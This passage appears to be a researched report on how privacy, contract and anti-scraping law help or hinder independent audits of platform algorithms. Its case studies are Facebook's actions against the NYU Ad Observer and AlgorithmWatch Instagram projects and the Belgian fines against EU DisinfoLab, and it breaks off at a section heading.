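# When privacy and data protection law obstructs independent investigation of AI systems

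## How outsiders study AI systems, and the laws they run into

An independent audit is a test of an AI system or algorithm by people its operator neither employs nor directs. Academics, journalists and campaign groups run such audits to find out, for example, whether a welfare agency's risk score singles out an ethnic group, or what a video app recommends to a thirteen-year-old. They often have to collect data about people or break a company's terms of use, so privacy and data protection law applies to them as well as to the companies. Companies, and sometimes regulators, have used this law to stop audits, but other parts of it have helped investigators gain access.

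Outsiders can check some algorithms by looking at their public output, but this doesn't work when the output is personalised. The public pages of a social network show what people posted, but not which posts the algorithm showed to which user. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, compared this with older media, where every reader of a newspaper got the same front page and firms such as Nielsen measured what audiences watched. Each user of a personalised service gets a selection that differs from everyone else's by an unknown amount, and usually looks at it alone. Releasing the source code would not solve the problem, because an algorithm can learn a discriminatory pattern from data without that pattern appearing in any line of code. Chatbots are similarly hard to check because their answers depend on the user's wording, the earlier conversation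 and often what the system has stored about that user.

An operator's own account of its system is a poor substitute for outside investigation. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, makes the largest ones hire outside auditors every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first such reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the accountancy firms EY and KPMG wrote using methods from financial auditing. One DSA rule forbids profiling-based advertising to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Meta, the auditors accepted the age that users had stated. The explanations that platforms give their users can also be wrong. The paper cites a study in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had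 never commented on anything. The paper draws only on the public versions of the audit reports. The confidential annexes may contain stronger tests, but outsiders cannot check.

### Six ways to audit from outside

The least selective method is scraping, the automated collection of data from a website or app. A scraper gathers posts in bulk, nearly all of them by or about people who have never heard of the study.

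Test accounts, or "sock puppets", help researchers study personalisation. Researchers invent users, vary one trait at a time, such as age or viewing history, and record what the algorithm shows each one. The method needs no real user's profile, though the recorded feeds still contain other people's posts. As Bodo and colleagues point out, researchers cannot tell whether an effect exists outside the artificial profiles without a comparison with real users.

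In data donation, real users volunteer to give researchers the data that a service shows them or holds about them, often through a browser extension. Bodo and colleagues built an extension called Robin, which sent a volunteer's web traffic through a server that copied and filtered it. They planned to recruit 1,600 people from an established Dutch survey panel and collect data for 24 months. Such a tool could in principle record everything a browser sends and receives, including encrypted pages, so the hard part was deciding what not to collect. Robin copied traffic only from a list of approved websites, and the team wrote filters to remove passwords, card details, private correspondence and data about people who had not agreed to take part.

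A persistent problem with data donation is that a volunteer can consent to sharing her own feed, but not on behalf of the friends whose posts and photographs appear in it. Bodo and colleagues saw an "almost unresolvable paradox" in this approach, because researchers cannot study how companies watch their users without watching the users themselves.

Some companies offer researchers an official interface, usually an API (a channel through which programs request data). It can provide data about millions of users, but the company decides what data to include and who can use it, except where a law such as Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to the data. Individuals can also make access requests. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any person can demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them. People who use or work for the same app can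 pool their copies, though most of the data each person receives is about that person.

Direct querying means sending prompts to a model and recording the replies. It involves the fewest people because the investigator writes the prompts, and personal data come in only if a prompt or reply mentions a real person. But it has the same weakness as the sock puppet. Invented prompts show what a model can do but reveal much less about what it does in real conversations. Those conversations are stored in logs, which are among the most private kinds of data.

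### What data protection law demands of an investigator

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the UK keeps its own version. Both cover personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including information posted publicly. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the controller and is responsible for it. A platform with a billion users and a university whose doctoral student runs a scraper are both controllers, and each needs a legal basis before processing the data.

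Three of the legal bases matter for audits. Consent can cover volunteers who donate their data, but not the strangers who appear in their feeds. A task in the public interest can cover university research, but only where EU or national law provides for the task, and a private body can use this basis only if that law extends to it. Many independent investigators must therefore rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their purpose against the interests and rights of the people whose data they use.

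The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a fairly generous view of that weighing in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026). Under the guidelines, researchers can often give their purpose significant weight, because genuine science benefits society as a whole. They must also consider what the people concerned would reasonably expect. Safeguards help their case only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

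Stricter rules apply to special category data, such as ethnicity, health, religion and political opinion, and to any data from which these could be deduced. The rules complicate audits for discrimination, since it is hard to show that an algorithm treats an ethnic group worse without knowing who belongs to it. The GDPR bans the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves, which the EDPB interprets narrowly. A politician's published opinions qualify. For ordinary users, researchers should check that posts on the platform become public only if the user actively chooses to make them so, and a revealing photograph posted by a friend does not qualify. EU or national law can add further exceptions for research.

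The research exemption, set out in Article 89 and several related provisions, lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and refuse to erase it where erasure would seriously impair the study. The part most useful to scrapers relaxes controllers' usual duty to tell people that their data is being used. Researchers who obtained the data from another source may skip individual notices if sending them would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly and still expects some public announcement, such as on a website. Researchers who rely on the exemption must adopt safeguards. They should use anonymised data, or pseudonymised data (codes in place of names), wherever that is enough, and riskier projects may also need ethical review or a secure computing environment.

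The EDPB has drafted six indicators for deciding whether an investigation counts as research: a systematic method, adherence to ethical standards, results that others can verify, independence, the aim of adding to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. Work that meets all six is presumed to be research, and anyone else has to justify the label. One of the Board's worked examples, a study of bias in generative AI by a start-up and a university faculty, easily qualifies. A campaign group with no ethics committee and no scientifically qualified staff would find it harder to qualify, even if it ran the same test. The Board invited comments on the draft until 25 June 2026, according to the Icelandic public portal Ísland.is.

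Reporters can rely on a separate provision, Article 85 of the GDPR, which obliges member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to create the exemptions that journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression need. Each country largely decides how far these exemptions go. Sweden's implementing act lifts most of the GDPR's duties from journalism and academic expression. The British exemption is narrower, and applies only where the controller reasonably believes that publication would be in the public interest and that compliance would be incompatible with the journalism. Research rules also differ across borders, because people's rights of access and objection can be limited for the sake of a study only where EU or national law provides for it. A team with members in two countries may therefore face different rules for the same dataset.

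### Contracts and anti-scraping law

An investigator who complies with the GDPR may still breach a contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which commonly forbid scraping, fake accounts or both. The company can suspend the account without going to court, and it can also sue for breach. The exemptions in Articles 85 and 89 relax data protection duties but do not by themselves provide a defence to such a claim. Bodo and colleagues, who examined the data protection questions at length, noted that their kind of monitoring could also conflict with contract law and intellectual property law, but left both aside. When investigators query a model directly, there may be no personal data involved, and the contract is often the main legal obstacle.

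In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and allows those who suffer loss to sue. Courts have considered for years whether the Act covers scraping a website against its terms.

### Why companies are cautious

Companies can cite a real precedent in Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that got its Facebook data through an academic. Commissioner Noah Phillips described how this happened in *Opinion of the Commission*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruling against the firm. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, led a laboratory there that already had a Facebook app. In 2014 he founded a separate company, signed a contract with Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate and repurposed the app. Facebook had just announced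 that apps could no longer collect data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps a year's grace, which made Kogan's app attractive.

Between 250,000 and 270,000 people were paid to take a survey and authorised the app, which then also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never used it. Half of the participants at first refused to authorise it. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifying information, but it still collected the participants' Facebook IDs. Kogan computed personality scores from the pages people had "liked", and Cambridge Analytica used the data to profile voters and target advertising.

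This was a commercial contract that used a laboratory's app, and nobody scraped anything. The app collected the data through Facebook's own developer interface, on terms Facebook had set, so a ban on outside research would not have addressed the cause. The affair still supports caution, because a platform cannot easily tell whether a lecturer's app serves a laboratory or a client, and it cannot take data back once it has shared them. Facebook demanded deletion after press reports in December 2015, and Kogan and the affiliate certified that they had complied, but Phillips records that others still held data.

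In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had deceived users about their control over their information, in part by sharing their friends' data with apps. The settlement included a 20-year order that requires Facebook to supervise third-party apps more closely and to cut off developers who fail to certify that they follow its policies or fail to justify why they need specific data (FTC, 2019). Facebook later cited the order as a reason to stop academics' research, but the FTC rejected that interpretation in 2021.

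A European regulator has held a platform responsible for the scraping of its users' data. In 2021, data from the accounts of 533 million Facebook users appeared on a hacking forum (ITPro, *"Unacceptable" data scraping lands Meta a £228m data protection fine*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of Meta under the GDPR, examined Facebook's search function and the tools that let people import their contacts into Messenger and Instagram. It concluded that Meta had breached Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into the design and default settings of their products, and fined it €265 million (Data Protection Commission, 2022). Its counterparts elsewhere in the EU agreed, and the summary of its *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2022) presents the result as their collective view. A platform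 that blocks scrapers can therefore cite a legal duty. But that duty concerns tools that were open to anyone, and it does not follow that Article 25 forbids supervised access for researchers whose names and purposes the platform knows.

The threat is also less immediate than the figure suggests, because Irish courts must confirm such fines before they fall due. Meta appealed, and more than two years later the two sides were still in court over whether the appeal should wait for an EU judgment. The Court of Appeal then ordered it to proceed, according to The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules* (2025). The Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

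### The incentive to refuse

Even though fines come slowly, a platform that lets data out can face a penalty, decades of supervision and a public scandal, while a platform that turns a researcher away has usually faced no consequences.

Access requests are the main exception. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook had not given him his data from "Hive", its internal data warehouse. The Irish regulator's preliminary draft decision proposes fines of up to €430 million, and the High Court rejected Meta's attempt to stop it in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). PPC Land puts the bottom of the range at €360 million. Refusing a request can therefore be expensive, but the right belonged to the man whose data Facebook held, and after almost eight years he had only a draft decision. Researchers had no comparable right of their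 own under EU law until the DSA created one against the largest platforms.

A company may also refuse for reasons unrelated to privacy, since an audit can embarrass it. The researcher will get the same letter whether the company is worried about leaks or bad publicity, so it is hard to tell from outside which concern led to the refusal.

Each refusal therefore raises several questions. Who invoked the law: a regulator, the people in the data, or the company under investigation? Did the law require the refusal or only allow it? What harm was expected, and would it have affected the volunteers, the strangers in their feeds, or nobody in particular? Could a less restrictive safeguard, such as filters like Robin's or pseudonymised data in a secure environment, have dealt with that harm and let the audit go ahead?

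## Facebook's closure of the NYU and AlgorithmWatch browser-extension projects

In the summer of 2021, Facebook objected to two research projects that relied on data donation through browser extensions. A team at New York University (NYU) was studying political advertising on Facebook, and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, was studying how Instagram, which Facebook owns, ranks posts. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that autumn, told both groups that they had broken its terms and collected data about people who had never agreed to take part. It had made a similar argument in 2019, when it disabled several advertising-transparency tools by changing its pages' code.

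### The 2019 change to Facebook's code

In 2017 Facebook users could see a political ad only if Facebook showed it to them. That September ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, released a browser extension that let users pool the ads they saw. The extension copied the text and picture of each ad that a volunteer scrolled past. It then clicked "Why am I seeing this?" and copied Facebook's explanation of whom the advertiser had wanted to reach. More than 16,000 people took part and collected over 100,000 political ads, according to ProPublica's *Facebook blocks ad transparency tools*.

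In January 2019 Facebook added code that ignored software-generated clicks on the button that revealed targeting information, so ProPublica's extension could no longer collect that information automatically. The filter was easy to write because browsers mark mouse clicks as trusted and software-generated clicks as untrusted. The change also affected tools run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and by the British group Who Targets Me, whose plug-in had 20,000 users according to Privacy International's *Facebook political advertising rules block transparency NGOs*.

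Facebook called the change a routine update against ad blockers and ad scrapers, and said these tools could expose people's information to bad actors. ProPublica noted that software could still like a page, play a video or click through on an ad, which are all actions that bots abuse. Facebook replied that it fought bots in other ways. It also offered a public archive of political ads as an alternative, but the archive then covered only three countries and left out information about targeting by race, religion or party. Facebook said that publishing those categories "could expose people's information" but did not explain how.

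Facebook blocked the extensions from collecting an explanation that it already gave to each volunteer and that the volunteers wanted to share. It did not have to show that any law forbade the sharing, because it controlled the page and could stop software from using the button that displayed the explanation.

### What the NYU extension collected

Laura Edelson, a doctoral student in computer science at NYU, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor there, took over ProPublica's project and released a new extension, Ad Observer, in 2020. It recorded the ads that volunteers saw on Facebook and YouTube, the explanation of why they saw them, and details such as who paid for them. Volunteers could add demographic information, but this option was off by default.

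The team published its results on its Ad Observatory website. In The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), Edelson said that about 16,000 people had the extension, and that they saw only a very small share of the millions of political ads on Facebook each year. Most of the website's data therefore came from Facebook's own archive, by then called the Ad Library. The extension added the targeting information that the library lacked.

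It also gave the researchers a way to check the library. Facebook asks political advertisers to declare their ads and tries to catch those who do not. In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy found several weaknesses that let a malicious advertiser avoid accurate disclosure. The Independent reported that more than 86,000 pages had run at least one political ad without proper disclosure, though Facebook later caught and archived those ads. In August 2021 Edelson estimated that Facebook caught about 90 per cent of undeclared political ads. She called that "pretty good", but said it still left hundreds of thousands of ads out of the library.

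A later, harsher study, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), examined 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. When Facebook had to classify undeclared ads itself, it often missed political ones and wrongly labelled others as political, according to the *Summary of findings* from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the NYU team's research group. The missed ads disappeared from the public archive. Researchers who have only the archive therefore cannot count them, which is the main reason an outside source of ads was worth having.

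### From the warning letter to the suspensions

Facebook first objected in meetings in June 2020. In Vice's *Facebook decides to let research project collecting ad targeting data continue*, Edelson said the company had told them the tool would break its terms, but she did not recall any mention of enforcement. On 16 October, about two weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook sent a formal letter. According to The Hill, Allison Hendrix, a privacy policy official at the company, wrote that Facebook understood the tool's intent but did not permit scraping, however well-intentioned. She asked the researchers to deactivate the extension and delete the data it had collected by 30 November. They refused, and the two sides kept talking after the deadline until the following summer.

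Facebook offered the team targeting data about the 2020 election through a programme called Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT), but they turned it down. Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, described the data as more comprehensive than what the researchers had scraped. Platformer's *Facebook scrapes some researchers* reported that FORT covered only the 90 days before the election and that researchers had to work on a laptop supplied by Facebook, so they could not run their own classifiers on the data. It also left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen. FORT may well have contained more data, but researchers could not use it to study ads in 2021.

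On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and their lead engineer. Hours earlier, Edelson had told the company that the team was studying disinformation on Facebook around the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), a free-speech organisation whose lawyers represented her and McCoy. This account comes from the researchers' side, and Facebook had been threatening to act since October 2020, so the timing is suspicious but doesn't establish that the disinformation research prompted the decision.

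The extension kept collecting ads, but the suspensions stopped the team's other work because researchers used their personal accounts to access the Ad Library's data interface and CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that tracked popular posts. Colleagues at NYU could not share their access because the terms for those services forbade it. The Ad Observatory and a private tool the team had built for civil society groups both went offline. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got their data through NYU also lost it, Edelson said in remarks reported by CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021).

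Edelson argued that a company worried about the extension would have blocked it, asked the browser stores to remove it, or sued. Facebook had shown in 2019 that it had the means. Instead, it cut the researchers off from data that it had itself made available and left the extension running, even though it said the extension invaded people's privacy. This is the strongest evidence against Facebook's explanation. A company can also suspend accounts to deter others from breaking its rules, but that is a way to enforce a contract and doesn't protect the people whose data the extension was still collecting.

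Edelson suspected a commercial motive. Facebook had not acted against Citizen Browser, a similar tool run by the non-profit newsroom The Markup, even though that tool recorded other content in volunteers' feeds as well as the ads. She thought Facebook treated NYU differently because NYU published how advertisers targeted people, which threatened Facebook's control of information about its own advertising market. Rebekah Tromble, a George Washington University academic who had advised on a data-sharing project with Facebook, gave a less suspicious explanation for such decisions. According to CJR, she wrote that cautious company lawyers tend to win the internal arguments because they fear liability.

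### Whose data did the extension expose?

Facebook set out its public case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). Clark wrote that the researchers had programmed the extension to evade detection and scrape usernames, ads, links to user profiles and targeting explanations. He added that the extension had collected data about Facebook users who had neither installed it nor consented.

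The technology site Protocol had reported in March 2021 that by "these users" Facebook meant advertisers' accounts, including the names and profile pictures of public pages that ran political ads. Most readers would have thought it meant the volunteers' friends. Facebook declined to comment when The Verge asked it to confirm this. Edelson pointed out that nobody can advertise on Facebook without a public page. The Ad Library already named political advertisers and showed what they had spent.

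Facebook gave a fuller explanation to Platformer. When private individuals paid to "boost" a post, such as an appeal for money, the extension collected their names and photographs. Facebook also said that the extension might collect similar details from comments on ads, and that the targeting explanations could help identify other people who had interacted with an ad.

The claim about comments is the weakest. The researchers had published the extension's code, and Mozilla reviewed it before recommending the extension to Firefox users. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* describes two reviews, covering the code and the volunteers' consent screens, and says the NYU team changed the code in response. Mozilla concluded that the extension collected no personal posts or information about friends and did not build user profiles on its servers. In a U.S. Senate letter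 (2021), Amy Klobuchar, Christopher Coons and Mark Warner noted that the extension read only what was inside the ad's frame, and asked Facebook what evidence it had of a risk to anyone else. Mozilla was not a neutral party, since Facebook had disabled Mozilla's own tool in 2019. But anyone could check Mozilla's conclusion against the code, and Clark's statement did not identify any code that contradicted it.

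Facebook was right about boosted posts. Edelson and McCoy (2021) said in the *New York Times* that they collected identifying information about advertisers, so the digital rights group EFF went too far when it wrote that the extension never included any personally identifying information. Someone who pays ten dollars to promote an appeal for a relative's medical bills is an advertiser under Facebook's system, but has a much stronger claim to privacy than a campaign committee does. The team could have dealt with this by discarding ads from private individuals or removing the names of those who spent very little.

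The privacy risk of publishing targeting explanations deserved more attention than it got. Suppose an advertiser targets people whom Facebook believes to be interested in a certain illness. People who like the ad do so under their own names, so a stranger who sees it on Facebook and looks up its targeting on the Ad Observatory can guess something about their health. Anyone to whom Facebook showed the ad could already make the same guess by clicking on the explanation, but the website would have made the explanation available to everyone. A minimum audience size, or broader targeting categories for sensitive subjects, would reduce the risk. FORT's exclusion of ads seen by fewer than 100 people may have served that purpose, although the senators had to ask Facebook why the exclusion existed.

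None of this required Facebook to end the project. After talking to the company, Platformer had the impression that Facebook might have accepted the extension if it had collected slightly fewer types of data.

### Facebook's appeal to the FTC order

Clark also justified the suspensions by writing that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", meaning the order from its 2019 settlement. Many readers understood this to mean that Facebook had no choice. Jonathan Mayer, who teaches computer science and law at Princeton, replied that the order limited how Facebook shared its users' information but did not stop users from telling someone else what they had seen on the site.

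Facebook soon conceded that the order had not forced it to act. It then argued, more narrowly, that the order required it to run a privacy programme and that the researchers had breached that programme. But Facebook wrote the terms that prohibited automated collection, and those terms let it give permission, so it could have approved the NYU extension at any time.

Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the suspensions. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) said that the consent order did not require the suspensions and allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He complained that Facebook had not told the FTC it would publicly invoke the order, and hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

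Levine's letter clearly expressed the view that the law did not require Facebook's refusal, but it settled less than the researchers' supporters suggested. Levine said that Facebook could make an exception but did not say that it had to, and he declined to take sides in the dispute. He was writing as the head of a bureau, and the FTC's commissioners never ruled on the NYU project. Facebook could have asked the FTC about the issue beforehand. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research* argued that even silence from the FTC would have helped the company, which could then have said that it dared not take the risk without guidance.

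### What became of the Ad Observatory

Facebook disabled the accounts about a week before the team was due to launch a version of the Ad Observatory for the German federal election. The team's work on Facebook stopped for about nine months, Edelson said in *Before Laura Edelson was the DOJ's chief antitrust technologist*, an interview for Reimagining the Internet. On 3 August 2022, a year to the day after the suspensions, NYU released a new version of the website for the US midterm elections.

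The extension was last updated in November 2022, and the Chrome Web Store still lists it, with 2,000 users. The team later shelved the Ad Observatory for lack of funding, according to a notice that a user quoted in Mozilla's *Reviews for Ad Observer*. Edelson moved to Northeastern University. WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the 'black box' of Facebook* reported that she and McCoy remained banned from Facebook and had to get their data through a research partner. They lost most of a year and one election because of Facebook's action, but a lack of money seems to have closed the project.

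### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch had far fewer resources than a university with outside lawyers, and its project ended sooner. The organization released its extension on 3 March 2020 with newspapers and broadcasters in France, the Netherlands and Germany. About 1,500 volunteers installed it over 14 months. The extension copied posts from their Instagram feeds into a database, which the team used to study which pictures and videos the algorithm showed people.

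AlgorithmWatch's (2021) main findings were that Instagram probably encouraged professional content creators to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if they left text out of their posts. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* summarised the first finding as encouragement to show skin. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that it could not precisely audit the algorithm. Facebook denied both findings and told AlgorithmWatch in May 2020, and again in March 2021, that the group's methods were flawed, but did not list the flaws.

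In early May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. Facebook said the project violated its terms, which prohibited automated data collection. It also said the project violated the GDPR because some of the data came from people who appeared in volunteers' feeds but had never agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter.

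AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were only looking at their own feeds and sharing them for research. Its published source code showed that the server deleted data about other people in those feeds as soon as it arrived. AlgorithmWatch nevertheless ended the project on 13 July and deleted the data it had collected, except for fully anonymised versions held by its media partners. It said it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. It made the story public in August, after Facebook had suspended the NYU accounts.

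Facebook told Engadget that it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times to help it comply and continue its research, and said, "We did not threaten to sue them." Both accounts may be accurate, since the words AlgorithmWatch quoted do not mention a lawsuit. But a small organisation could reasonably hear them as a threat, especially after the formal letter Facebook had sent to NYU. In its reply to Engadget, Facebook referred to privacy in general and did not mention the GDPR, so its legal argument is known only from AlgorithmWatch's brief description.

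### Can a volunteer consent for other people?

Facebook was right that the volunteers' agreement did not cover everyone in their feeds. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, such as a volunteer looking at a friend's photographs, but an organisation that receives copies of those photographs cannot rely on that exemption.

EFF argued that privacy means deciding who knows information about you, and that a project based on informed volunteers is compatible with it. The argument works well for the NYU extension, which ignored friends' posts, but less well for an Instagram feed, which consists largely of other people's pictures. Some of those people may have private accounts and have chosen who can see their pictures.

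Collecting people's data without their consent can still be lawful if another legal basis applies. Facebook itself lets users export their friends' comments and messages along with their own data, as Platformer pointed out, and does not ask those friends for consent. If third-party consent were always necessary, this export tool would have the same legal problem.

Advertisers raise fewer problems. Data about a company are generally not personal data, but data about a named candidate or a private person who boosts a post are. Someone who pays to show a message to strangers can expect them to see and discuss it. If the GDPR had governed the NYU project, the team would have had a good argument for processing political advertisers' names without their consent, and a weaker one for names in an ad for a family fundraiser.

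### The legitimate-interests test when data are deleted on arrival

The GDPR still applies to data that AlgorithmWatch said it deleted. Article 4 defines processing to include both collecting and erasing data, however briefly the data is held. If a photograph of a volunteer's friend reached the server and the software deleted it a second later, AlgorithmWatch had still processed it and needed a legal basis. Without the friend's consent, the obvious basis for a private organisation was legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which involves three steps.

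The organisation must first have a legitimate interest. Investigating whether a service used by hundreds of millions of people rewards users for posting pictures of undressed people easily qualifies as one.

The processing must also be necessary for that interest. Because AlgorithmWatch deleted the friends' posts on arrival, it is hard to see why they had to reach the server at all. The extension could perhaps have filtered them out in the volunteer's browser. The NYU tool came closer to this, because it picked out the ads and left the rest of the page where it was. AlgorithmWatch might have replied that Instagram's pages were hard to sort in the browser, or that it needed to update its filters without asking 1,500 people to install a new version. Either reason could justify holding the posts on the server very briefly. AlgorithmWatch's public statement gives neither, and a regulator would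 probably have asked first why the posts were sent to the server.

The last step is to weigh the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. Deletion greatly strengthens AlgorithmWatch's case. If the code worked as described, nobody looked at the friends' posts, nobody could search them, and no copy remained for a hacker to steal. The remaining risks were a programming error or an interception on the way to the server. The GDPR calls for particular care with children's data, and many Instagram users are teenagers, but it is hard to see how a picture that software discards unseen could harm a child. The people in the feeds would not have expected the copy to be made, though they probably would not have expected Facebook's own uses of the same picture either.

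Some posts would have contained special category data, for which AlgorithmWatch also needed an exception. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public might have covered posts on a public account, but not those on a private one. The group also had to justify not notifying the people who appeared in the feeds. It could have argued that notifying them was impossible, since it would have had to keep their data to find them.

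Deletion also cannot have covered everybody. AlgorithmWatch published findings about professional content creators and politicians, so it must have kept at least some information about their posts long enough to analyse it. It has a good case for keeping these data, because the posts came from people who were seeking an audience and, in the politicians' case, votes. But that case is distinct from the argument about deletion and needs to be assessed separately.

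AlgorithmWatch probably had the stronger argument on balancing, but its case was weakest on necessity. A change to the extension might have fixed that weakness without stopping the study.

### What no court decided

No court ruled on either project, and neither AlgorithmWatch's account nor Facebook's reply mentions a complaint from a regulator or from anyone in the volunteers' feeds. The GDPR leaves enforcement mainly to regulators and the people whose data are involved, so it is uncertain whether Facebook could have sued over the alleged breach. Facebook could have argued that its own duty to secure users' data required it to act. That argument had some force in 2021, the year users' data leaked on a hacking forum, but Facebook would have had to explain why a published extension with 1,500 volunteers posed a comparable danger.

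Facebook would probably have led with the contract claim, which was simpler. A judge would still have had to decide whether an extension that records what its user is already looking at collects data "using automated means". Edelson and McCoy maintained that they had not broken the terms. It was also unclear whether Facebook could enforce the terms against an organisation that received data from volunteers, or only against the volunteers themselves, and AlgorithmWatch had designed its extension to keep them anonymous. Facebook could have strengthened its claim by rewriting the clause, which required only 30 days' notice. The EU has since barred the largest platforms from using such clauses against researchers who qualify for access to public data under the DSA, but AlgorithmWatch had no such protection in July 2021.

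## The Belgian fines against EU DisinfoLab and one of its researchers

Facebook objected to the NYU and AlgorithmWatch projects on behalf of other people, none of whom is known to have complained. In the Belgian case, regulators in France and Belgium received more than 240 complaints, starting in August 2018, about a study of political tweets by EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian non-profit that researches disinformation. In January 2022 Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, fined the organisation €2,700 and one of its researchers, Nicolas Vanderbiest, €1,200. In its *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the authority accepted that EU DisinfoLab could study the tweets without asking the people who wrote them, but objected to how the group prepared the study and, above all, to its release of the raw data.

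### The study of the Benalla tweets

The study concerned a scandal that Le Monde broke on 18 July 2018. Alexandre Benalla, a close aide of President Emmanuel Macron, had acted as if he were a police officer, according to the trade magazine Computable. The affair was widely discussed on French Twitter, where a small number of accounts generated much of the traffic. Vanderbiest was then a researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain and a volunteer at EU DisinfoLab, which he had co-founded. He wrote about these hyperactive accounts on his blog on 23 July. EU DisinfoLab then commissioned a fuller study to find out whether the accounts belonged to ordinary activists or whether someone was inflating the story with disinformation.

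Vanderbiest used commercial monitoring software to collect data from about 55,000 accounts. The study sorted more than 3,300 of them into four political communities centred on the conservative right, the far-right National Rally, the left-wing France Insoumise, and a mix of news media and Macron's party. It described the left-wing group as containing some false positives. The study also drew on Vanderbiest's earlier work to judge how close accounts were to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik.

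Critics attacked the findings before the study was published. One asked on Twitter for the method and sources so that others could test the hypothesis. On 5 August Vanderbiest tweeted a link to two spreadsheets containing the political classification and raw Twitter data, including users' profile biographies. On 7 August EU DisinfoLab put two more files online, one of which labelled identifiable accounts "Russophile". Anyone with the links could download them. The study appeared on 8 August and said that only interested researchers and accredited journalists would get the raw data.

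### What the authority held about the analysis

The authority assessed the analysis and the release of the files separately. It did not hold that the analysis lacked a legal basis or needed consent. It also accepted that one study could have both scientific and journalistic purposes, so EU DisinfoLab could claim both exemptions.

EU DisinfoLab needed an exemption because it had not told the 55,000 account holders that it was using their data. It did not qualify for the research exemption because it kept no record of its data processing and had no public privacy policy explaining its method or how far it had pseudonymised the data. It pointed to five press interviews announcing the study, but these did not refer readers to any such policy.

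The authority accepted EU DisinfoLab's claim to the journalism exemption. Belgium had not yet written Article 85 of the GDPR into national law, so the authority applied a Belgian act from 1992 and rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court had ruled that a man who filmed police officers in their station and put the video online might count as a journalist. The authority's inspectors wanted to deny EU DisinfoLab the exemption because it had not signed up to a code of journalistic ethics, but the authority overruled them. It accepted that warning people could have compromised the study, though it did not explain how. Presumably some users would have deleted their tweets or objected.

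A Belgian research group might not get the same result today, because a law that took effect soon after the study limits the journalism exemption to those who follow rules of journalistic ethics.

Even in 2018, the exemption excused EU DisinfoLab only from notifying people individually. The group still had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis done before the work starts of the risks to the people in the data and ways to reduce them. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one whenever data processing is likely to create a high risk. The authority found that the study created a high risk because it profiled people's politics on a large scale, but EU DisinfoLab had made no assessment. During the investigation, the group sent the inspectors undated compliance documents and only later admitted that these had not existed at the time of the study.

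The authority also found that EU DisinfoLab had broken the GDPR's security rules. EU DisinfoLab had not kept the files in a secure place under its own control or replaced the account names with codes, so one volunteer could release thousands of people's political labels from his own company's Dropbox account. It blamed its failure to report this data breach to the authority on the pressure of media attention and threats against its members. The authority found two more violations, a missing register of data processing and missing contracts with software suppliers, but dropped both because the GDPR had applied for only about two months.

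The authority described the political labels as special category data but did not identify an exception that allowed EU DisinfoLab to create them. Anyone planning a similar study therefore cannot tell from the decision which exception, if any, would apply.

### Why releasing the files was unlawful

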